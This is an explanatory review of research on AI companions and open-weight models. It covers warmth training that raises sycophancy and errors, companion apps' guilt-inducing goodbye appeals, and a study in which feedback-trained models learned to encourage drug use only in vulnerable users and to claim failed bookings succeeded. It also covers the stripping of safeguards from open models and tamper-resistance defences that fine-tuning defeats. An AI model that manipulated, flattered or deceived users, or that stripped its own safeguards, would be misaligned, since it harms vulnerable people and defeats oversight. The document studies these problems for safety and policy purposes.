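A companion app offers conversation for its own sake, usually with a character who acts as a friend or partner. An earlier study, cited in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), found that about half of the users of Replika, one of the best-known apps, had a romantic relationship with their companion. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that all three bring in more when people stay longer.

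The most detailed account of how a company builds such a product comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the models behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from Llama 3.1 and trained 15 successive versions. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. If r is the score it gives a reply, then:

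P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

A reply that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73 percent of the time. Other models predicted how real users would react, including whether they would send another message within ten minutes. Meta used that prediction and predicted thumbs-up reactions to help select training examples, but it relied mainly on the annotators because users' behaviour is a noisy signal. In week-long randomised comparisons, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

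A reply that makes someone feel guilty about leaving counts as a success on the ten-minute measure, just as an interesting reply does. Meta's models may not have learned to use guilt, though, since annotators could have marked such replies down.

Character.AI has moved from building its own models towards using other companies' models. In an August 2024 statement, which Willison (2024) quotes, the company said it had originally pre-trained its own models but now saw an advantage in using more third-party ones and putting more resources into post-training. Its chief executive later said it relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

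A companion's behavior also depends on its instructions, which include a description of the character. On some apps, any user can write that description. A character may be clingy because it was described that way, because the company fine-tuned the model on what keeps people talking, or both. Separating the two causes requires an experiment that changes one and keeps the other fixed.

### Warm models make more mistakes

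In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took about 1,600 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Qwen and a Mistral.

The warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models say that it does not work, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

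The researchers also added a sentence to each question about the user's feelings, the user's own guess at the answer, or both.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong guess at the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong guess and an emotion | 12.1 |

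The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages. Even the smaller increases matter, because the original models were wrong only 4 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the task.

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is called sycophancy. It differs from the persuasion in earlier sections because the model isn't steering the user towards a goal of its own or anyone else's. Sycophancy could still strengthen a false belief, but the researchers scored the models' answers and did not measure what users came to believe.

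Warmth itself seems to cause the extra errors. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, their error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced the gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Except for the smallest Llama, the warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

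Instructing three of the original models to be warm also made them less accurate in some cases, by as much as 14 points for Qwen when users held wrong beliefs, but the losses were smaller overall and less consistent than with fine-tuning. A company can therefore cause some of this damage without any training.

These were factual questions with one right answer, and companion users may rarely ask a medical exam question while confiding that they are sad. On the other hand, the training conversations were ordinary, and companies that build companions may train on much more emotional material, which could make the effect stronger.

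### Does warmth weaken refusals?

Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, conclude instead that warmth training weakens refusals because of how the training data is built. In ordinary warm conversations, a friendly reply nearly always goes along with the user, so a model may learn friendliness and compliance together.

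To fix this, they rewrote both sides of the training conversations, making the users blunt and sceptical and keeping the replies warm and calm but firm. The table shows how often each model answered 300 harmful requests without a recognisable refusal.

| Model | Original | Trained on warm replies | Trained on warm replies to blunt users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 27.7% |
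| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Ordinary warmth training made two models less safe and two safer. Llama's result is weak evidence because the model had almost no restraint to lose. Another experiment, which trained models on an existing collection of empathetic conversations, had worse results. Qwen's rate rose from 40 to 75 percent and Mistral's from 60 to 88 percent. But Cheung and Yang did not test a neutral or cold version of the training, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning in general, which can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless.

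The remedy did better than ordinary warmth training on all four models in the table, though SmolLM3 and Qwen still answered harmful requests slightly more often than before training. On a second set of harmful prompts, the remedy did worse for Qwen, which answered 37.7 percent of them, compared with 32.1 percent after ordinary warmth training. Only three of the experiment's eight comparisons remain significant after correction for multiple tests. In a repeat of the experiment with mental-health conversations, the remedy did better than ordinary warmth training in all eight comparisons, but Qwen still answered 66 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 51 percent before training.

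Cheung and Yang also made the users in the training data blunt while leaving the replies unchanged. SmolLM3 then answered only 18.0 percent of the harmful requests, Llama 22.3 percent and Qwen 35.7 percent. Making the replies warm as well raised all three rates and lowered only Mistral's. This suggests that most of the protection comes from the blunt users and that warm replies still weaken it, a less hopeful conclusion than the paper's own.

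The scoring is also crude, because a program just looked for about 30 stock phrases of refusal. It would count a kind refusal in unusual words as harmful, and it could count an answer that included an apology as safe. The unaltered Qwen model scored 40 percent in one experiment and 51 percent in another, so differences of a few points mean little. The evidence that warmth training reduces accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces refusals.

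### Learning from users' approval

A company can also train its model on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model, which initially behaved well in nearly all cases, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the model tried and failed to book a ticket, and users disliked hearing that the booking had failed.

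Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers had designed the settings so that such replies earned approval. The result was more surprising when only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew about them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

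A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose harmful encouragement earns one point from a vulnerable user, loses one point with anyone else, and an ordinary reply earns zero. The average reward is then:

encourage everyone: 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

encourage only vulnerable users: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = +0.02

A model that encourages everyone does very badly, but one that encourages only vulnerable users does slightly better than one that never encourages anyone. This advantage remains however few vulnerable users there are, as long as the model can identify them.

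Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of travelling.

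All of these users were simulated, but Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. The invented evidence in the courtroom experiments of 2026 is a similar problem. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem has reached real products.

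Meta's later work shows that a company can train on real users' reactions at scale and increase engagement. But average engagement doesn't show whether a small group of users fared badly. To check, a company would have to look separately at conversations with its most isolated or dependent users.

### When a user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of short conversations. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye contained an emotionally manipulative appeal. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, made no such appeals in 200 farewells.

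In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots, users said goodbye in only 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations. If that held for the five apps, about 4 to 9 percent of their conversations would include an appeal of this kind. The share could be higher among heavy users, since longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five appeals taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange like this and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

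| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Protests at not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
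| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The headline figure, that appeals increased engagement up to 14 times, is based on the number of messages, which was close to zero after a neutral goodbye. The most effective appeal kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Some of the increase may be ordinary conversation, because "one more thing" invites a reply more than "goodbye" does. Comparing the appeals with a friendly question also would have shown how much.

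Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the messages people sent after the other appeals. Enjoyment didn't seem to be why people stayed. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave. The effect of "one more thing" was about the same after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

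The curiosity hook was the most effective appeal and the one that people minded least. Begging and grabbing made people much more likely to say they would quit, which gives a company a reason to remove those appeals, but the curiosity hook didn't have this effect. A company that trained its model on continued use and watched for complaints would probably end up with more curiosity hooks, much as sales training can favour one-sided advice that shoppers don't notice.

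None of this shows that training caused the appeals. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the appeals come from optimisation, the developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. On three of the apps, the researchers tested randomly chosen popular characters, who may have been written to be needy. A company could test whether fine-tuning is the cause by running the same characters on its model before and after fine-tuning and counting the appeals.

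### The case for warm companions

De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that companions can make people feel less lonely, mainly by making them feel heard. In one experiment, people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. A week is too short to show the effects of relying on a companion for years, but the benefit is a good reason not to treat warmth as a defect, and so is the harm a cold reply can do to someone in distress.

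The benefit also doesn't seem to require the tactics. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that companies could in theory provide the good effects without the bad ones. The farewells on Flourish support him on what happens when users leave. To maintain accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and correctness together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They haven't tested either idea.

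### Laws on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. As enacted, the law doesn't require operators to retest a model after fine-tuning it, but they have a reason to, because a new version that ignored the suicide procedure could put them in breach.

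Over two years, lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety, hundreds in all. Karpas reports that most focus on disclosure rather than manipulative design. Disclosure can matter a lot when people don't know what they are talking to, as with the loan customers who bought far less once they learned that the caller was a chatbot. But companion users nearly always know already, and Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that knowing this doesn't stop people from responding emotionally.

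The courts may act before the legislatures do. Families of users who killed themselves are suing Character.AI, and Pennsylvania is suing it because characters on the app claimed to be licensed medical professionals, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. The company has meanwhile replaced several models with a new set. If a legislature required retesting after such a change, the tests would need to include users who are sad, mistaken or trying to leave, because general tests missed the damage in both the warmth and the user-approval experiments.

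## Who answers for altered copies of open-weight models?

Often nobody answers for altered copies. A company that releases a model's weights can't recall them or see what people do with them. Under the European Union's AI Act, almost nobody who fine-tunes a model takes on the duties of its original developer. Someone who uses an altered copy to manipulate people may be breaking the law, but they can run it on their own computer, where nobody else can see it. Thousands of models without safeguards are free to download, and researchers know very little about how often people use them for persuasion.

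### What a developer gives up

Dombrowski and colleagues list four kinds of safeguard. A developer can keep dangerous abilities out of the model, train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, or control who has access. Filters and access control stop working once the weights are public, because users can run the model without the filter and the developer can't revoke their access. Persuasive ability is hard to remove without spoiling honest uses, so the developer is left with training the model to refuse, which further training can undo.

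Being unable to see how people use a model may matter more for persuasion than for other kinds of misuse. A request for help with a nerve agent looks dangerous by itself, but a message urging someone to move their savings may look ordinary until a company notices that one customer has sent it to fifty thousand people.

### How many altered copies there are

The most recent count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers found 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers.

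Production rose from about 89 new originals a month to about 338 after someone released a tool in late 2025 that automates the removal. The tool accounts for a little over half of the recent ones, so people using other methods were also producing more than the earlier average.

These figures count entries on the site, which may include duplicates. GPT-5 sorted the entries, and nobody checked a sample by hand. An "uncensored" model can still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests.

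In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced which models on Hugging Face descend from which others, and identified 11,598 as lacking effective safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84, and all 84 lacked them. If p is the share of the 11,598 that were identified correctly, the chance of that result is p⁸⁴, which falls below 5 percent when p is below about 0.965. So probably at least 96 percent of the flagged models lack effective safeguards, though the test doesn't show how many such models the method missed.

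Download counts are harder to interpret, partly because one person or server can download a model many times. Lin and colleagues found 25 models with more than a million downloads each. The most downloaded, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had safeguards to remove. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 percent of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models of every kind, most of them presumably harmless.

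Many of the altered models are small enough to run on a good laptop. In the 10a Labs data, 41 percent of entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights. Models of that size can persuade people, as a small Llama model did in the 2025 political experiments.

### What people use them for

Some altered models almost certainly help criminals, but there is little evidence on persuasion. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend a model without safeguards. More than a third are general chatbots. 10a Labs classed 411 as explicitly malicious, a category that includes hacking, fraud, malware and other harmful content, but gave no separate figure for fraud. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. That is an average of seven each, so most probably have few users.

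Lin and colleagues looked at websites and underground forums as well as GitHub. People there mainly used such models for sexual role play, hacking and malicious code. One website, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

The clearest link to manipulation comes from an earlier study, cited by Lin and colleagues, of 212 criminal services built on language models. Some wrote phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. None of these counts shows how many people such messages deceived, or whether a standard model would have written them equally well. They would also leave out a political campaign or fraud gang that ran its own copy privately.

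### Testing the worst case before release

Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what developers of open-weight models had published by 2025 and found that most had tested only the safety-trained version. Meta reported assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for its Llama models but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba reported that Qwen 2.5 seldom complied with requests about crime and fraud. DeepSeek reported no safety tests. These documents gave no sign that the companies had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

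Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous altered copies could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused, and they also fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI was tracking, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

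Fine-tuning against refusals cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The version meant for release scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. The model scored higher than human experts after OpenAI fine-tuned it for biology.

The altered models were still weaker on most tests than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. In biology they matched or slightly outperformed the best open models from other companies. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the threshold. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI had fine-tuned its own model but not the others, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step forward than it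 was.

The tests did not cover persuasion. A comparable test would fine-tune a model to be as persuasive as possible, then measure how much it changes people's views on harmless topics, compared with a control group and with models already available. This would be slow and expensive because persuasion has to be tested on people, whereas a computer can mark biology questions. It is feasible, though, since Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they used a reward model to make a small Llama model more persuasive, but only after Meta had released the weights.

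### Google's threshold and OpenAI's decision

The largest developers publish rules about which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its rules, and Google added a threshold for manipulation to its own.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its problems need solutions across society. It said it would instead rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning, investigate misuse, and support laws that help people trace AI-generated content.

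Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's framework still calls for fine-tuning a model during testing if the company plans to release the weights, but only for the risks the framework tracks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from those risks in April, so the framework did not require a worst-case persuasion test of gpt-oss in August.

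Google introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that people could misuse a highly manipulative model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. They also said that Google's research had identified ways to evaluate how AI manipulates people. The April 2026 revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. It adds lower warning levels for several other risks, but not for manipulation.

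Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model that crosses its threshold for manipulation. It argues that harm from manipulation would build up slowly and that society can defend itself, so stricter security would hold back innovation too much. To cross the threshold, a model must change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" and be reasonably likely to cause severe harm. The threshold includes no number, so whether a shift of 13 points after a conversation would count is a matter of judgement.

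OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new Californian and European laws. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks but defines levels of danger only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

Monitoring makes sense for ChatGPT, where OpenAI can watch for coordinated campaigns, but OpenAI can't monitor a copy of gpt-oss on someone else's computer. Google's point about slow harm has a similar weakness, because slow harm gives a company time to withdraw a model it hosts, but the company can't withdraw weights it has published. Both companies release open-weight models, but their reasoning is considerably weaker for those than for hosted ones.

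### What European law requires

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a finished sales chatbot, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The ban on manipulation is in the rules for systems. Article 5 forbids anyone to supply or use a system that materially distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). It applies whether the model inside the system is an original or an altered copy. A chatbot that persuades people to buy a slightly worse book is probably not banned, because the harm is too small.

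Chatbots that companies bring to market after 2 August 2026 must also tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidelines add that AI agents must disclose whom they are acting for, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks. Releasing the weights doesn't remove these duties. Providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Commission has been able to impose fines since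 2 August 2026.

Providers of models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations have much lighter duties, and they are exempt from most of the paperwork if the models are free and open source. The small models that people most often alter are well below that threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out when the AI Act's duties for models apply. People who modify someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

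Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of text. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning all 405 billion weights on 54 million tokens takes:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (54 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰

That is about 100,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, someone would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens. If a modifier can't find out how much computing power the original took, the threshold for models with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The fine-tuning in this example would still be about 25,000 times too small. Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document only the changes and the new training data.

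Computing power is a poor guide to how much restraint a model has lost, even though it is a reasonable guide to what the model has learned. Removing a model's safeguards could greatly increase the risk while using hardly any computing power. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the threshold as an indication of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the question that really matters. The Commission may therefore have some room to treat the removal of safeguards differently. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

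The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by Orrick, another law firm, says that any fine-tuning the developer does counts as part of the same model, however small the change. The developer is therefore responsible for small changes that an outsider could make without becoming responsible for them.

European lawmakers have been stricter about sexual images than about manipulation. In 2026 they banned AI systems that come to market without reasonable measures to prevent non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people or child sexual abuse material. Mayer Brown notes that providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Article 5 does not explicitly require suppliers to build in similar protection against manipulation.

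### Releaser, modifier or deployer

Many people and companies can help make and distribute an altered model. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid a developer to make a version of one of Mistral's open models that rarely refuses requests. 10a Labs found 73 versions of it repackaged by other people, and 77 GitHub projects that used either the model or Venice's service. If someone used a repackaged model like these to commit fraud, the original developer, the modifier, the company that paid for the change and the person who repackaged it would all have contributed in some way.

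The case for holding the original developer responsible is that it can act before anyone has a copy and knows people will fine-tune the model. Dombrowski and colleagues think a responsible developer should build safeguards that withstand foreseeable accidents and attacks. But if developers had to answer for everything that strangers do with their models, few would release any. It would be more reasonable to require developers to test the worst case and publish the results, which OpenAI has shown is possible for two kinds of risk.

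Modifiers who strip out safeguards do so on purpose, which is a good reason to hold them responsible. But they would be hard to find and regulate. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 of them, and 61 percent had published only one model with its safeguards removed. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. That approach is unlikely to work with a thousand hobbyists. Other modifiers loosen a model's restraint without knowing it, since harmless fine-tuning can also have that effect. They could at least run a standard safety test before and after training and publish both results.

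The deployer puts the model in front of people, knows what it is for and can see how they react. When the deployer is a shop or an AI companion company, it should probably bear most of the responsibility, and the Article 5 ban already applies to it. A fraudster will ignore such duties, and licence terms do little to stop misuse either. Lin and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the open models without safeguards that powered web applications were being used in breach of their licences.

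Lin and colleagues want the websites that host models to do more, and note that Hugging Face stepped in only after users complained. Three accounts made 52 percent of the repackaged copies in the 10a Labs data, so acting against a few accounts could affect a large share of the supply. One of the three has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models survive elsewhere. A third of the models Lin and colleagues identified had also spread to other platforms. Removing models would make them harder for casual users to find, but probably wouldn't stop determined users.

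### How much does one more open model add?

Open weights have large benefits. People can adapt a model to their own language or work, and a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to another company. Safety research also depends on them. Most of the experiments on why fine-tuning weakens restraint used open models, because outsiders can't examine or retrain the weights of closed ones.

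Defenders of open release also argue that one more model adds little danger when similar ones are already available. Google's framework lets the company consider this when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first find that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

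For persuasion, the added effect of an altered model would be:

added effect = effect of the altered model − effect of the best alternative

Altered models may be no better than standard closed models at promoting conspiracy theories. Some standard closed models raised belief by more than the altered GPT-4o did, though in a separate experiment.

The argument is much weaker for topics on which closed models refuse. An altered copy that argues for extreme acts offers something that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 don't. Gemini 3 Pro is still an alternative, but it will stop being one if Google's later models refuse as consistently as the other two. Altered open models therefore become more useful to people who want to do harm as closed models become more restrained. The gap may also be wider for larger open models, as it was for dangerous knowledge.

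An altered copy can be riskier than a hosted model that is equally persuasive. A company that hosts a model can notice a persuasion campaign and close the accounts behind it, but an altered copy can keep running as long as someone pays to run it.

Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten releases is 5 percent more dangerous than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but the last release is 63 percent more dangerous than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI already uses one for biological weapons, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google defines its manipulation threshold by the extra harm compared with a world without generative AI, but it can still consider other companies' models when deciding whether to release its own.

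## Can restraint be made to survive fine-tuning?

Developers can protect a model's restraint fairly well against accidental loss, but no method yet reliably protects it from someone who has the weights and wants to remove it. Filtering the pre-training data withstands deliberate training best, but while this works for dangerous knowledge, it probably can't work for persuasion.

A company that hosts its model controls any later fine-tuning and can add protection at that stage, but one that publishes the weights has to build in all its protection before release.

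### Filtering the pre-training data

Fine-tuning easily brings out what a model already knows, but it has to teach whatever the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the total computation, and the models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects.

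The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of specialised text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training defences. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

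The filtered models still answered questions about dangerous biology well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 can cheaply run more. They expect getting good training data to be the greater obstacle. The collection of datasets and tests from which they took their biology texts reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

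Neither advantage carries over to persuasion. Techniques for altering a virus appear in relatively few documents, which use distinctive words, but information about what makes people hesitate, trust or give way is spread across novels, advice columns, court reports and family arguments, in ordinary words. A list of terms that caught every appeal to guilt would also catch a large part of the web. Anyone who wanted to teach a filtered model to persuade could also find examples easily.

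O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and tendencies. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently withstand fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering can suppress precise facts but not tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which don't depend on such facts. This is speculation from a small number of models, and nobody tested manipulation, but persuasion also seems to draw more on tendencies than on precise facts.

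Filtering could even backfire. Some researchers think a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, in which case a model that had never read about confidence tricks might be worse at recognising one. A developer could still remove narrow material, such as the scripts that fraud gangs give their callers, but this would remove some specialised technique and leave the model's general persuasive skill.

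### Safety training that resists change

Qi and colleagues, who showed that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, also tried to extend its effect further into the reply. They trained Llama 2 on replies that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. When testers supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful reply, the model continued harmfully 57 percent of the time before this training and 4.5 percent afterwards. Its answers to ordinary requests became only slightly worse, winning 49.5 percent of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8. The model also kept more of its restraint through harmless fine-tuning, but deliberately harmful fine-tuning still undid it.

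Later methods aim directly at the person doing the harmful fine-tuning. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen of them and found two strategies. Anchoring tries to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but tries to make its general abilities collapse at the same time, so that the attacker gets a useless model. Under either strategy, the developer can rehearse the attack during safety training, by minimising:

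L(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ is the model θ after a simulated attack

L is the ordinary training loss, which covers both refusing harmful requests and being useful. R is a penalty on the attacked model, either for being harmful or for still being useful, and λ is the penalty's weight. The simulated attack has to stop, usually after very few steps, but a real attacker can keep going.

Zloczower and colleagues tested the defences against an attacker who keeps training the model. They applied six of the defences to four open models and trained each defended model on harmful examples at three strengths, for 72 runs in total. A judge scored the replies from 0 to 1 by how much they would help someone with a harmful request. In all 72 runs, the model ended up scoring higher than it had at release, by 0.37 on average. After training at the greatest strength, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 scored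 between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version scored 0.528.

One defence did withstand the attacks on one model, Zephyr, whose score never rose above 0.07. But the defence had already made Zephyr much less capable. Before any attack, the defended model averaged 43 percent on four tests of general ability, compared with 66 percent for the undefended version. The researchers ran each combination only once, and safety scores are noisy, but 72 results in the same direction are very unlikely to be due to luck.

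In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They took 21 open models, five of them with published defences, and searched for the most damaging version of each of nine kinds of tampering. They counted only versions that kept at least 90 percent of the model's score on a knowledge exam. After tampering, every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness. A defence called TAR, which uses simulated attacks during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the exam had fallen from about 45 to 18 percent before any tampering. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

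Some of these defences can do better against weak attacks if their settings are adjusted first. Hossain and colleagues tried a short training run with only a little harmful data. Adjusting one defence to this attack lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, and adjusting another lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B. Harmless fine-tuning also did less damage to one of the published defended models (average score 0.26) than to the ordinary Llama (0.35).

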